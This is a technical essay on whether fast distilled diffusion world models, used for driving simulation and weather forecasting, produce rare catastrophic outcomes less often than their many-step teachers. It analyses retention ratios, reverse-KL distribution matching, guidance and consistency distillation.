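# Do Fast Distilled World Models Underweight Rare Catastrophic Outcomes?

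## World models, distillation and the rare outcomes at issue

A world model is a learned simulator that takes past observations and, usually, an action, and generates the observations that could come next. Feeding its output back in with a new action each time produces a rollout, which is one run of the simulation from a starting state, such as twenty seconds of camera footage from a simulated drive. Engineers have long built simulators from equations and hand-written rules, and they can often state the conditions under which those equations hold. A world model learns its behaviour from recorded data instead. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that its validity therefore depends on assumptions about the data and about how well the model generalises.

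Their survey distinguishes three uses of world models. A planner can compare candidate actions by running each one through the model. A policy, the program that picks the actions, can learn from generated rollouts instead of real experience. A developer can test a finished policy inside the model before deploying it on the road. An outcome that the model never generates has no effect on the plan, the training or the test.

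*Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) notes that safety-critical interactions are sparse in driving logs and expensive to validate. That scarcity is much of the reason for wanting a generative simulator. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a car turning left across oncoming traffic. The crossing will most likely be clear, but a pedestrian could step out from behind something that blocks the view, and whether accelerating is defensible may depend on that less likely outcome. Developers now speed up world models by training a copy that needs far fewer computing steps. The question is whether the copy still produces the pedestrian as often as the original did.

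### How a diffusion model draws a sample

Many video world models are diffusion models or flow models, which are closely related. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes what the two have in common. Training gradually adds noise to real data until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to reverse the process. Given a partly noisy sample and its noise level, the network predicts the direction in which the sample should move to become slightly more like data. To generate something new, the sampler starts with pure noise, then repeatedly evaluates the network and takes a short step in the predicted direction until the noise is gone. Diffusion and flow models derive this direction differently, but both generate samples by solving a differential equation whose path runs from noise to a finished sample. Because the direction changes along the path,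 a sampler that takes a few long steps tends to miss the endpoint that many short steps would reach.

The variety in outcomes comes from the starting noise. If the sampler adds no further randomness, each starting point leads to exactly one outcome. The probability of the pedestrian appearing is then the share of starting noise that leads to a video with the pedestrian in it, which is tiny when the outcome is rare.

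Most systems also apply guidance, a sampling setting that pushes outputs towards the prompt or other condition. In its usual form the network makes two predictions at each step, one with the condition $c$ and one with an empty condition $\varnothing$, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t,\varnothing) + w\,[\,\epsilon(x_t,c) - \epsilon(x_t,\varnothing)\,]$$

Here $x_t$ is the partly noisy sample, $\epsilon$ is the network's estimate of the noise in it, and $w$ is the guidance scale. At $w=0$ the condition has no effect, at $w=1$ the sampler uses the conditional prediction unchanged, and above 1 it goes beyond that prediction. Going beyond it strengthens the match with the condition and, according to Lai and colleagues, typically reduces diversity.

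Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, measured the drawback of strong guidance on the image generator SD3.5-Large. A guidance scale of 7 gave the best results with one image per prompt. When they drew a small batch and kept the best image, a scale of 3.5 did better than 7, and with larger batches even a scale of 1 did better than 7. Strong guidance made more prompts succeed reliably, but it also left more prompts with no success in 256 attempts. Guidance can therefore make rare outcomes rarer before any distillation, and a model's reported hazard rate is hard to interpret without the guidance setting.

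### Why dozens of steps are too many

The compute needed for sampling grows linearly with the number of steps, as the survey *Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026) notes. GenCast, a diffusion model for global weather, needs 39 network evaluations to advance the forecast by 12 hours, according to *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* by Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026). A 15-day run therefore takes 1,170 evaluations, or about half an hour on a data-centre GPU, and 50 runs for a single storm take around 25 GPU-hours. The GPU time required limited how many storms Chalumeau and colleagues could study.

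A forecaster can wait half an hour for a result, but closed-loop simulation needs new frames as it runs. The policy picks an action, the simulator moves the vehicle, the world model generates the next camera frames, and the policy picks its next action from those frames. The frames can't be computed in advance because they depend on what the policy does. The driving simulator in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) generates eight frames at a time, which last 267 milliseconds at 30 frames per second, that report's threshold for real time. The single-camera version takes 118 milliseconds to generate them on one GPU, including 84 milliseconds for two denoising steps. At roughly 42 milliseconds a step, about five steps would fit into the time available, while fifty would take more than two seconds.

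Policy training and testing do not always have to run in real time, but they need many rollouts. *GE-Sim 2.0* (2026), a paper on a video simulator for robot manipulation, identifies multi-step diffusion as the throughput bottleneck when policies run across many tasks in parallel. Better equation solvers help without retraining, but they still need too many steps for real-time agents, according to the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026). Developers have therefore turned to distillation.

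Distillation starts from the slow many-step generator, the teacher, and trains a student to copy its behaviour in a few steps, typically one to four. The aim is fewer steps, and the student's network need not be any smaller. There are two main families of method:

- Distribution matching compares the distribution of the student's outputs with the teacher's, usually through a measure called reverse KL divergence, and adjusts the student to shrink the difference.
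- Consistency distillation trains the student to jump from points along the teacher's own path straight to the path's endpoint.

Developers also combine the two methods. *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* (2026) describes an interactive world model trained first with consistency distillation, then with distribution matching to improve visual quality and reduce drift over long rollouts.

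### The retention ratio

Let $A$ be a hazard: a defined severe outcome, such as a collision with the pedestrian, whose probability per rollout is small. Let $p(A)$ be its probability under the teacher and $q(A)$ its probability under the student, with the same starting states and the same actions. The retention ratio is

$$\frac{q(A)}{p(A)}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the student produces the hazard as often as the teacher does, and 0 means that the student never produces it. If the teacher produces the collision once in 1,000 rollouts and the student once in 5,000, the ratio is 0.2. The ratio exceeds 1 if the student produces the collision more often than the teacher. An average over many situations can mislead, because a student that doubles the hazard at one junction and never produces it at another, equally dangerous junction still averages 1.

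The usual quality scores may well stay level or rise while the ratio falls, which would make the loss hard to notice. If a hazard occurs once in 10,000 clips, a test set of 1,000 clips will contain 0.1 examples of it on average, so a student that never generates it loses nothing measurable. Its scores may even improve, because concentrating on typical outcomes tends to produce cleaner samples. The distilled version of *NVIDIA OmniDreams* beat the many-step bidirectional model on a standard video-quality distance (24.8 against 26.8, lower being better) and on how well an off-the-shelf detector found the vehicles in its footage. These are useful improvements, but neither score measures how often dangerous events occur.

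More direct evidence comes from image generation. Wang, Wu and colleagues compared five distilled students with their multi-step teachers on four benchmarks, 20 comparisons in all. Every student led when each model had one attempt per prompt. As the number of attempts rose towards 256, the teacher overtook the student in 16 of the 20 comparisons, which suggests that the extra attempts were finding successes outside the student's narrower range. The study measured only successes on image prompts, and 256 draws are informative only about outcomes with a probability of around one percent or more. An outcome with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear in about one in forty batches of that size. The study shows scores rising as variety shrinks, but at frequencies far above those of most serious accidents.

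Distillation does not inevitably lose rare outcomes. In *Diffusion Distillation for Efficient Weather Ensembles*, Yang, Briant and colleagues (2026) compressed a multi-step weather teacher model into a student that needs one network evaluation per forecast step, and reported that the student preserved skill on extreme events.

Comparing a distilled student with its teacher is hardest for the hazards that matter most, because they are rare and the teacher takes much more compute to sample. At GenCast's speed, 10,000 fifteen-day teacher runs would take about 5,000 GPU-hours and would contain, on average, one instance of a one-in-10,000 outcome.

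### A faithful copy of a wrong teacher

The retention ratio compares two models. It says nothing about the real world, whose probability for the hazard we can call $r(A)$. The three are related by

$$\frac{q(A)}{r(A)} = \frac{q(A)}{p(A)} \times \frac{p(A)}{r(A)}$$

The first factor on the right is the retention ratio, which distillation controls, and the second is a property of the teacher. Weather forecasters use a close counterpart of the teacher's factor called the frequency bias, which is the number of events forecast divided by the number observed. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) gives a frequency bias of 1.52 for a physics-based model on record heat, meaning the model predicted 52% more heat records than occurred. The three AI models in the comparison predicted too few records for each of heat, cold and wind.

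Errors in the two factors can compound or cancel. If a teacher generates a rare outcome at half its real frequency, and the student generates it at half the teacher's rate, the student ends up at a quarter of the real frequency. But if the teacher generates hazards at 1.5 times their real frequency and the student loses a third of them, the student would look well calibrated by accident.

For tropical cyclones, the underestimation starts in the teacher's training data. GenCast trains on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model, and ERA5 underestimates the maximum winds in cyclones. Chalumeau and colleagues found that GenCast's peak winds are lower still than ERA5's at short and intermediate forecast ranges. A student with a perfect retention ratio would inherit both shortfalls from its teacher, so they should not be attributed to distillation.

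The real frequency is also the hardest of the three to estimate. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, found that rankings of forecasting models can reverse when the only change is the dataset used as ground truth. The retention ratio avoids that problem because it depends only on the two models, and anyone with access to both can draw as many samples as their budget allows.

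### Hazards on request and hazards that have to turn up

In the left-turn example, an engineer can prescribe the hazard by specifying, as an input, a pedestrian who walks into the road from behind a parked van. The world model then generates the footage. The engineer can instead specify only the junction and the traffic, run the turn 10,000 times, and count how often a pedestrian steps out. This is a sampled hazard, which the model must produce by itself at the right frequency.

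A student may render a pedestrian well every time one is requested, yet produce none in 10,000 unprompted runs. Published demonstrations tend to show requested hazards. Waymo (2026), introducing its world model, shows a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant in the road, scenes that its engineers can produce through language prompts and other controls. Such scenes are useful for testing a policy against dangers that someone has thought of, but they are not evidence of how often an unprompted run of the same model would include another car drifting into the lane.

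The retention ratio applies to outcomes the distilled model generates unprompted, and which outcomes those are depends on how much of the scene the user fixes. If an outside traffic simulator supplies the path of every car and pedestrian, the video model has little influence over whether two of them collide, so a loss of rare collisions would have to come from the simulator.

### Missing kinds and shortened tails

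A student can lose a hazard in two ways. It may stop producing a whole kind of event, so that no pedestrian ever emerges from behind a van. Or it may go on producing the event in milder forms, so that collisions still happen but only at walking pace. To tell these apart, let $S$ be severity, for instance impact speed or peak wind, and compute the ratio at each threshold $u$:

$$\rho(u) = \frac{q(S>u)}{p(S>u)}$$

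For a missing kind, $\rho$ is zero at every threshold. For a shortened tail it starts near 1 and falls as $u$ rises.

The ratio of the student's probability of exceeding a threshold to the teacher's can fall steeply as the threshold rises. Suppose, for illustration, that the teacher's peak storm winds are normally distributed with a mean of 40 metres per second and a standard deviation of 8, and that the student's are also normal, with the same mean but a standard deviation of 6. The ratio is 1 above 40 metres per second and about 0.34 above 52. Above 64, which the teacher's storms exceed about once in 740, it is about 0.02, so a student whose spread is a quarter too narrow loses nearly all of the worst storms.

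Even without distillation, weather models can forecast storms in the right place but at the wrong strength. FGN, a fast AI ensemble model that makes each forecast step in a single pass, gave more probability to the observed storm positions than the leading physics-based ensemble did for about 90 percent of the 41 storms that Chalumeau and colleagues scored for 2025. But its peak winds were too weak at short and intermediate ranges, an error that checking only whether and where the storms appeared would have missed.

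Van Velthoven and colleagues use two scores. One grades the probability that a forecast gives to crossing a threshold beyond the local historical record, and the other also accounts for how far past the threshold the forecast goes. Both include cases in which no record was broken, because even a perfect forecast of the average outcome will look too weak if it is judged only on events that turned out extreme. On these scores, AI ensembles beat the physics-based one for record heat, and their lead grew for more extreme records, though this was partly because the physics-based system predicted too many record highs. Fast models can evidently give usable probabilities for rare outcomes, at least for heat.

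The distinction also determines whether a loss can be corrected. An analyst who knows that a student produces a hazard at a fifth of the teacher's rate can count each instance five times, but if the student never produces the hazard, there are no instances to reweight. Ma and colleagues similarly argue that, for world models in general, better calibration cannot recover a hazard outside the possibilities the model represents. A broad enough definition of the hazard will also hide a complete loss. A student that never generates a wrong-way driver but produces slightly more rear-end collisions can have a retention ratio of 1 for "collision".

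## How distribution matching can drop rare outcomes

Reweighting cannot bring back a hazard that the student never produces, so it matters whether training tends to cause such omissions. The distribution matching loss penalizes the student very little for dropping a rare outcome.

### Forward and reverse KL

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric, so there are two versions. With $p$ for the teacher's distribution and $q$ for the student's, they are

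$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right] \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right]$$

Forward and reverse KL are both averages of a log ratio of the two models' probabilities, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Forward KL averages over the teacher's outputs, so an outcome that the teacher produces and the student almost never does contributes a large ratio, and the divergence is infinite if the student gives that outcome zero probability. Reverse KL averages over the student's outputs, so an outcome the student never produces adds no term, while a student output that the teacher would hardly ever produce adds a large one.

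A mode is a cluster of similar, likely outcomes. When a student is too limited to match the teacher exactly, training with forward KL tends to spread the student's probability over all the modes (mode-covering), while reverse KL tends to concentrate it on the main ones (mode-seeking).

### One training step

*One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation* (Yin, Gharbi and colleagues, 2023) introduced distribution matching distillation, or DMD. The densities $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are hard to compute for images, but the gradient of reverse KL requires only their scores. A score is the slope of the log density, $\nabla_x \ln p(x)$, and it points in the direction that makes a sample more probable. The method is practical because diffusion models already estimate scores.

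The student $G_\theta$ starts with the teacher's weights and turns starting noise $z$ into a finished sample in one pass. Each update then goes as follows:

1. The student generates a sample, $x = G_\theta(z)$.
2. The algorithm picks a random noise level $t$ and adds fresh noise $n$, giving $x_t = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t n$.
3. A frozen copy of the teacher predicts the clean sample behind $x_t$, and a simple formula converts the prediction into the teacher's score, $s_p(x_t,t)$.
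4. A second network, which began as another copy of the teacher but trains continuously on the student's outputs, gives the student's score, $s_q(x_t,t)$, in the same way.
5. The algorithm sends the difference between the two scores back through the student.
6. The second network trains on the new student samples, so that it keeps up with the changing student.

The gradient in the fifth step is

$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}_{z,t,n}\left[\lambda_t\,\big(s_q(x_t,t) - s_p(x_t,t)\big)\,\frac{\partial G_\theta(z)}{\partial\theta}\right]$$

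where $\lambda_t$ is a weight for the noise level. Gradient descent moves against this direction. The teacher's score pulls each sample towards outputs that are likely under the teacher, and the student's own score, with its sign reversed, pushes samples away from places where the student is already crowded. When the two scores agree everywhere, training stops.

The second step adds noise because early in training the student's samples may lie where the teacher has almost no density, and a score there is meaningless. The noise blurs both distributions until they overlap. The training loop never uses samples from the teacher.

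### Why a missing outcome gets little correction

Every gradient in this loop is computed from a sample the student generated. If no starting noise leads to a pedestrian stepping out, the two scores have no such sample to adjust. *Data-Forcing Distillation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on few-step video models, states that once the student drops a mode, the loss supplies no gradient that would bring it back.

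Let $h = p(A)$ be the probability of the hazard $A$ under the teacher, and suppose the student never produces the hazard but otherwise matches the teacher perfectly. The student then gives each remaining outcome slightly too much probability, by a factor of $1/(1-h)$, and the reverse KL is $-\ln(1-h)$, which is above zero. But multiplying a density by a constant does not change the slope of its logarithm, so the teacher's and student's scores agree at every sample the student produces. The gradient is therefore zero even though the loss is positive. Strictly, this holds only before noise is added to the samples.

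The same problem arises when the student still produces a hazard but at the wrong frequency. If the hazard forms a cluster far from ordinary outcomes, a student that produces it at a fifth of the right rate can have correct scores in both clusters. *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) described this limitation for score matching in general. When the components of a distribution are fully separated, any reweighting of them fits equally well. Yin and colleagues cited this property of scores as a reason to expect DMD to drop modes.

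Noise helps by joining the clusters. Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026) showed in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* that the clean scores contain almost no information about the clusters' relative weights, but that this information appears at intermediate noise levels where the clusters overlap. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) adds that the weights can still be wrong at noise levels too low to connect the clusters.

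For a rare hazard with probability $h$, this signal exists but is faint. The teacher's score at a noisy sample is a weighted average of the score for the hazard and the score for everything else, and the hazard's weight is the probability that the sample began as a hazard. If the student never produces the hazard, that weight, averaged over the student's noisy samples, is at most $h/(1-h)$ at any noise level. For a one-in-10,000 hazard, this is about a ten-thousandth, and the two networks would have to estimate their scores accurately enough for such a small contribution to be detectable in the difference between them. Adding the same noise to two distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them, so before weighting, the penalty for missing the hazard is no larger at any noise level than it is without noise.

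Dennehy and colleagues also found that, for two well-separated Gaussian clusters, the squared error in a mixture weight is at most about three times the squared error in the scores, averaged over noise levels. This bound would be reassuring for a component with weight 0.4, but it rules out the complete loss of a component with weight 0.0001 only if the averaged squared score error is no more than a few billionths. I would not expect a large video model to come near that figure, though the weights may well be less sensitive to score error than the bound allows.

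Their experiment with handwritten digits shows how such an error could go unnoticed. The target was a mixture of 40% ones and 60% eights. With an ordinary noise schedule, the relative error in the generated share of ones was at most 1%. With a schedule designed to weaken the signal about the mixture weights, the error grew to 31%, but the digits looked about as good. These were multi-step models and neither digit was rare, so the result supports the mechanism but doesn't measure how DMD affects hazards.

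Yin and colleagues saw mode dropping in DMD. In a two-dimensional demonstration with two target clusters, distribution matching alone recovered only the cluster nearest the starting point. The student recovered both clusters when they added a regression loss, which trained it to reproduce outputs the teacher had generated in advance from a fixed set of starting noises. When they removed this loss from the image models, one grey car kept reappearing among the samples. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard comparison of generated and real images where lower is better, also rose from 2.66 to 5.58 on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10.

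The regression loss works because it averages over the teacher's outputs, including kinds that the student does not yet produce. But it can protect only outcomes that appear in the stored pairs. The ImageNet run used 25,000 pairs, which would include a one-in-10,000 outcome two or three times.

Later versions dropped the regression safeguard. In *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis*, Yin, Gharbi and colleagues (2024) estimated that making the pairs for the image generator SDXL would take about 700 GPU-days, and objected that the regression tied the student to the teacher's sampling paths. Removing the regression worsened the ImageNet FID from 2.62 to 3.48, but updating the student-tracking network five times per student update brought the FID back to 2.61. FID on 50,000 images can't show whether this also restored rare modes, since a one-in-10,000 outcome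 would account for about five of the images.

### What a dropped hazard costs

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CoDMD*, a paper on video distillation, prove a small result that makes mode-seeking exact. Let the teacher be a mixture of non-overlapping components $P_1,\dots,P_K$ with weights $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$, and restrict the student to copying just one of them. On the region that component $j$ occupies, the teacher's density is $\pi_j$ times the component's own density, so the ratio inside the reverse KL is $1/\pi_j$ everywhere and

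$$\mathrm{KL}(P_j\,\|\,P) = -\ln \pi_j$$

A student that shows only one type of outcome has the lowest loss when it picks the one with the highest probability under the teacher. For example, suppose the teacher gives a left turn a 97% chance of a clear crossing, a 2.99% chance of a near miss and a 0.01% chance of a collision. A student that shows only clear crossings has a loss of 0.03 nats, compared with 3.5 for only near misses and 9.2 for only collisions.

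Real students can represent far more than one component, so the restriction is artificial. But the formula also applies to a student that drops only the collision and copies everything else. If we treat everything else as a single component with weight 0.9999, that student's loss is $-\ln 0.9999$, or about 0.0001 nats.

Making the standard deviation of a single Gaussian dimension 1% too small also increases the student's divergence by about 0.0001 nats. A video has many thousands of dimensions, and a better fit in any one of them could reduce the divergence as much as recovering the entire hazard.

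Partial losses follow from the same approach. Let the student produce the hazard with probability $\rho h$, where $\rho$ is the retention ratio, and let it match the teacher in every other respect. Only the split between hazard and no hazard then matters, and the reverse KL is

$$\rho h \ln \rho + (1-\rho h)\ln\frac{1-\rho h}{1-h}$$

For small $h$ the second term is close to $h - \rho h$, which gives

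$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \approx h\,(\rho\ln\rho - \rho + 1)$$

Averaging over the teacher instead gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \approx h\,(\rho - 1 - \ln\rho)$$

| Retention ratio $\rho$ | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Reverse KL at $h$ = 1 in 10,000 | Forward KL at $h$ = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15$h$ | 0.19$h$ | 0.000015 | 0.000019 |
| 0.1 | 0.67$h$ | 1.40$h$ | 0.000067 | 0.00014 |
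| 0.01 | 0.94$h$ | 3.62$h$ | 0.000094 | 0.00036 |

The two divergences barely differ when the student halves the hazard's probability. The gap widens as that probability approaches zero, because reverse KL levels off at $h$ while forward KL grows without limit. But even when the student makes the hazard 100 times less likely, forward KL is only 3.6$h$, or 0.00036 nats in the example. An event this rare will have little effect on any loss that averages over ordinary outcomes. *One-step Diffusion Models with $f$-Divergence Distribution Matching* (2025) describes how developers have tried replacing reverse KL with forward KL and several other divergences, but changing the divergence does not remove the factor of $h$.

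The bigger practical difference is how strongly each loss pushes back up the probability of a hazard that the student has started to lose. Per unit change in $\ln\rho$, the reverse KL changes by $h\rho\ln\rho$ and the forward KL by $h(\rho-1)$. In magnitude, these are about 0.35$h$ and 0.5$h$ at a retention ratio of 0.5, and about 0.05$h$ and 0.99$h$ at 0.01. Under reverse KL, the correction weakens as the hazard becomes rarer in the student, so a hazard that has almost disappeared is the hardest to recover.

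### An ideal student would keep the hazard

Even under reverse KL, an unrestricted student at the exact optimum has a retention ratio of 1 for every hazard, because both divergences are zero only when $q$ equals $p$. In their analysis of DMD in *SDMD*, Kim, Li and colleagues (2026) note that averaging over noise levels does not change this. They also show that training is not guaranteed to reach the optimum from every starting point. Any loss of rare outcomes must come from limited capacity, imperfect scores or training that stops too early.

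Capacity matters because a neural network is a continuous function of its starting noise. To produce both a clear road and a pedestrian, a one-step student has to switch between them somewhere in the space of starting noise, and near the switch it may generate half-formed pedestrians. Suppose a student can keep a one-in-10,000 hazard only by producing these smears equally often, while the teacher produces them once in a billion. The same formula, with $\rho$ = 100,000 for the smears, gives a reverse KL of about 0.001 nats. Dropping the hazard adds only a tenth of that, so the student achieves a lower reverse KL without it. Under forward KL, the student does better by keeping the hazard, because the smears add only 0.0001 nats and dropping the hazard completely makes the divergence infinite. More steps ease the problem by letting the student settle the outcome in stages. In their 2024 paper,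 Yin and colleagues moved to four steps for SDXL after finding one step too hard, partly because of limited model capacity.

The scores are also least reliable in the regions where rare outcomes lie. Kim and colleagues point out that a teacher's learned scores can be poor where it has little density. In their two-dimensional example, low noise left stray samples with bad directions, while high noise gave better support but blurred the target's structure and let the samples collapse onto one mode. The student-tracking network learns only from student outputs, so it has fewer examples of hazards when the student produces fewer of them.

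The length of training also limits how often a rare outcome appears in the student's samples. The four-step SDXL run used batches of 128 for 20,000 iterations, or at most 2.56 million student samples. If the student produced a one-in-10,000 outcome at the teacher's rate, the outcome would appear in roughly one batch in 78, about 256 times in all. If the student's retention ratio were 0.01, it would appear only two or three times. The samples were also spread over three million prompts, so most prompts came up once or not at all. Similarly, when a world model is distilled, an outcome that is rare at one particular junction may never come up there.

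A one-step student's starting point makes this problem worse. Given pure noise, a denoising network's best prediction is close to a blurred average of all the possible outputs. A student that starts with the teacher's weights but has to generate its output in one pass therefore doesn't initially produce the teacher's rare outcomes and has to learn them during training. Li, Zou and colleagues (2026) study multi-stage video distillation in *DistillAlign* and argue that DMD sharpens the modes its starting student already covers but cannot recover the ones it misses.

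### Guidance changes the target

The algorithm that developers run often departs from reverse KL in another way. For text-to-image models they usually apply guidance to the teacher's score and leave the student's score unguided. *Decoupled DMD* (2025) shows that the resulting update direction splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{s_p(x_t \mid c) - s_q(x_t \mid c)}_{\text{distribution matching}} \;+\; (w-1)\,\underbrace{\big[s_p(x_t \mid c) - s_p(x_t \mid \varnothing)\big]}_{\text{guidance}}$$

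As before, $c$ is the condition, $\varnothing$ the empty condition and $w$ the guidance scale. The first part vanishes when the student and teacher agree. The second part does not depend on the student's distribution, so it generally stays nonzero even then. When $w$ is above 1, training therefore no longer settles on an exact copy of the unguided teacher, and the earlier reassurance about the ideal student no longer applies.

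When the researchers trained with the guidance part alone, the student quickly learned to make good images in a few steps, but then its images became oversaturated and noisy, and training collapsed. Training with distribution matching alone was stable but gave clearly worse images. They concluded that in these models guidance drives the conversion to few steps, and distribution matching mainly keeps training stable.

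Some of the loss that seems to come from mode-seeking may therefore come from guidance, which narrows the teacher's distribution. Distillation makes that narrowing permanent in the student. Yin and colleagues used a guidance scale of 8 for SDXL and 1.75 for an older model, so the two students were trained to match quite different targets. The size of this effect in a world model depends on how strongly its developers guide the teacher during distillation.

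### What adversarial terms add

Many recipes add an adversarial loss, borrowed from generative adversarial networks (GANs). A second network, the discriminator $D$, learns to tell real samples from the student's, and the student learns to fool it. In the standard form the discriminator maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{data}}[\ln D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\ln(1-D(x))]$$

The 2024 version of DMD adds noise to the real and generated images before the discriminator classifies them, and attaches the discriminator to the network that tracks the student. The real images come from a dataset, so the discriminator's loss can correct mistakes in the teacher that pure distribution matching would copy. Adding this loss lowered the ImageNet FID from 2.61 to 1.51.

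The real data used in the adversarial loss includes outcomes that the student lacks, but it affects the student only indirectly. The student's gradient still passes through its own samples, so a real image of a pedestrian affects the student only if it changes the discriminator's slope near something the student already generates. The penalty for missing a hazard is also small. With a perfect discriminator, the adversarial loss measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded and symmetric variant of KL. Dropping a hazard that makes up a share $h$ of the real data raises this divergence by about $\tfrac{1}{2}h\ln 2$, or 0.35$h$, which is roughly a third of the penalty under reverse KL.

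The evidence is more favourable for broader variety. Yin and colleagues report that a larger adversarial weight can increase diversity, because real data is more varied than the guided teacher's outputs. In their SDXL tests, training with the adversarial loss alone gave an FID of 13.77, against 19.32 for the full method (lower is better), though the images matched their prompts less well. The usual objection is that adversarial training is unstable. In *Decoupled DMD*, a student trained with guidance and a discriminator still collapsed after 4,000 iterations, and Chen and colleagues dropped the adversarial term from their video method partly because of instability.

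An adversarial term also makes the retention ratio harder to interpret. If the teacher produces too few collisions and training against real footage raises the student's collision rate above the teacher's and closer to the real rate, the ratio exceeds 1 because the student has improved.

### Why developers accept mode-seeking

Developers have good reasons to use a loss with these properties. A student with four steps cannot reproduce everything its teacher does, and if it doesn't drop some outcomes, it usually blurs many of them. Li and colleagues found that students trained to cover the teacher's modes could produce videos that looked blurry or unfinished, and that DMD then sharpened them. In one run, 1,000 steps of DMD raised the score on VBench, a standard set of video-quality tests, from 82.60 to 84.74, but made the videos less varied. By step 2,500, the score had slipped to 83.90 and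 variety was still falling.

Yin and colleagues' SDXL student scored an FID of 19.32 in only four steps, while the teacher scored 19.36 using 100 network evaluations. They reported only a slight loss of diversity, so someone who wants one good picture loses very little by using the student.

A simulator's users need its outcomes to occur at the right frequencies, including outcomes that would look like flaws in a demo video. Li and colleagues warn that large motions and rare dynamics may lie in the teacher's lower-density regions, which strong mode-seeking can suppress. A car swerving across two lanes is probably an example of such motion.

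## What consistency distillation does to rare outcomes

Consistency distillation, the other main family of methods, trains the student to copy the teacher's output for each noise vector, without comparing their distributions. An exact copy would keep every hazard at the teacher's probability, so any drop in that probability must come from the student's errors.

### The flow map

When a diffusion model adds no randomness after the starting noise, its path from noise to sample follows the probability-flow equation. Song, Dhariwal and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency Models*, use the form

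$$\frac{dx_t}{dt} = -t\,s_p(x_t,t)$$

where $t$ is the noise level and $s_p$ is the teacher's score. The sampler starts at $t=80$, where the image is almost pure noise, and solves the equation backwards to $t=0.002$.

The paths from different starting points never cross, so the equation pairs noisy and clean samples one to one, as *Improved Techniques for Training Consistency Models* (2023) notes. The flow map $\Psi_{t\to 0}$ takes any point on a path to that path's endpoint. A consistency student $f_\theta(x_t,t)$ approximates this map in a single network evaluation.

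For starting noise $z$ at the highest level $T$, the teacher's and student's probabilities for a hazard $A$ are

$$p(A) = \Pr[\Psi_{T\to 0}(z)\in A] \qquad q(A) = \Pr[f_\theta(z,T)\in A]$$

If the student equals the flow map, the same noise vectors lead to the hazard in both models, so the retention ratio is exactly 1 however rare the event is.

### The consistency loss

One way to learn the flow map is to run the teacher to the end from many starting points and train the student on the results, but this takes a lot of compute. Song and colleagues instead used the fact that all points on a path share an endpoint, so the student should give the same output at any two of them. Their loss is

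$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda(t_n)\,d\big(f_\theta(x_{t_{n+1}},t_{n+1}),\;f_{\theta^-}(\hat x_{t_n},t_n)\big)\Big]$$

Training takes a clean example from a dataset and adds noise up to level $t_{n+1}$. The teacher then takes one step along the path to a slightly less noisy point, $\hat x_{t_n}$. The student produces an endpoint from each point, and $d$ measures the difference between the two endpoints, for instance by squared difference. The parameters $\theta^-$ are a slowly updated copy of the student's, which keeps the target steady, and $\lambda$ is a weight that depends on the noise level.

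A student that always returned a blank image would give perfectly consistent outputs across noise levels. To rule this out, the network's design forces it to return its input unchanged at the lowest noise level. The student then learns correct outputs for higher noise levels, one level at a time.

Song and colleagues prove that if the loss is exactly zero, the student's largest error anywhere, including on the noise vectors that lead to rare hazards, shrinks to zero as the gaps between noise levels shrink. The proof also requires an accurate enough equation solver and a student whose output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. But real training only makes the average loss small, which leaves room for large errors on one noise vector in 10,000.

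### Continuous time and MeanFlow

With finite gaps between noise levels, each target contains some solver error. Lu and Song (2024), in *Simplifying, Stabilizing and Scaling Continuous-Time Consistency Models*, shrink the gap to zero. The requirement is then that the student's output stays constant along the teacher's path:

$$\frac{d f_\theta(x_t,t)}{dt} = \nabla_x f_\theta\,\frac{dx_t}{dt} + \partial_t f_\theta = 0$$

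Earlier attempts at this had been unstable, but Lu and Song stabilised the training and scaled it to 1.5 billion parameters. On ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels, their largest student reached an FID of 1.88 in two steps, compared with 1.73 for a teacher that takes 63 steps.

MeanFlow, which Geng, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling*, introduced, learns jumps between any two points on a path. Let $v(z_t,t)$ be the velocity along the path at time $t$. The average velocity between an earlier time $r$ and $t$ is

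$$u(z_t,r,t) = \frac{1}{t-r}\int_r^t v(z_\tau,\tau)\,d\tau$$

and a model that knows $u$ can jump straight from $t$ to $r$ with $z_r = z_t-(t-r)\,u$. Computing the integral during training would be slow. Multiplying both sides by $t-r$ and differentiating with respect to $t$ removes it:

$$u = v - (t-r)\,\frac{du}{dt}$$

The network learns to match the right-hand side, using its own current estimate in place of the derivative. A consistency model is the case where $r$ is always 0, so every jump goes to the end of the path. *Flow map matching with stochastic interpolants* (2024) similarly derives the consistency loss as a special case of distilling a flow map.

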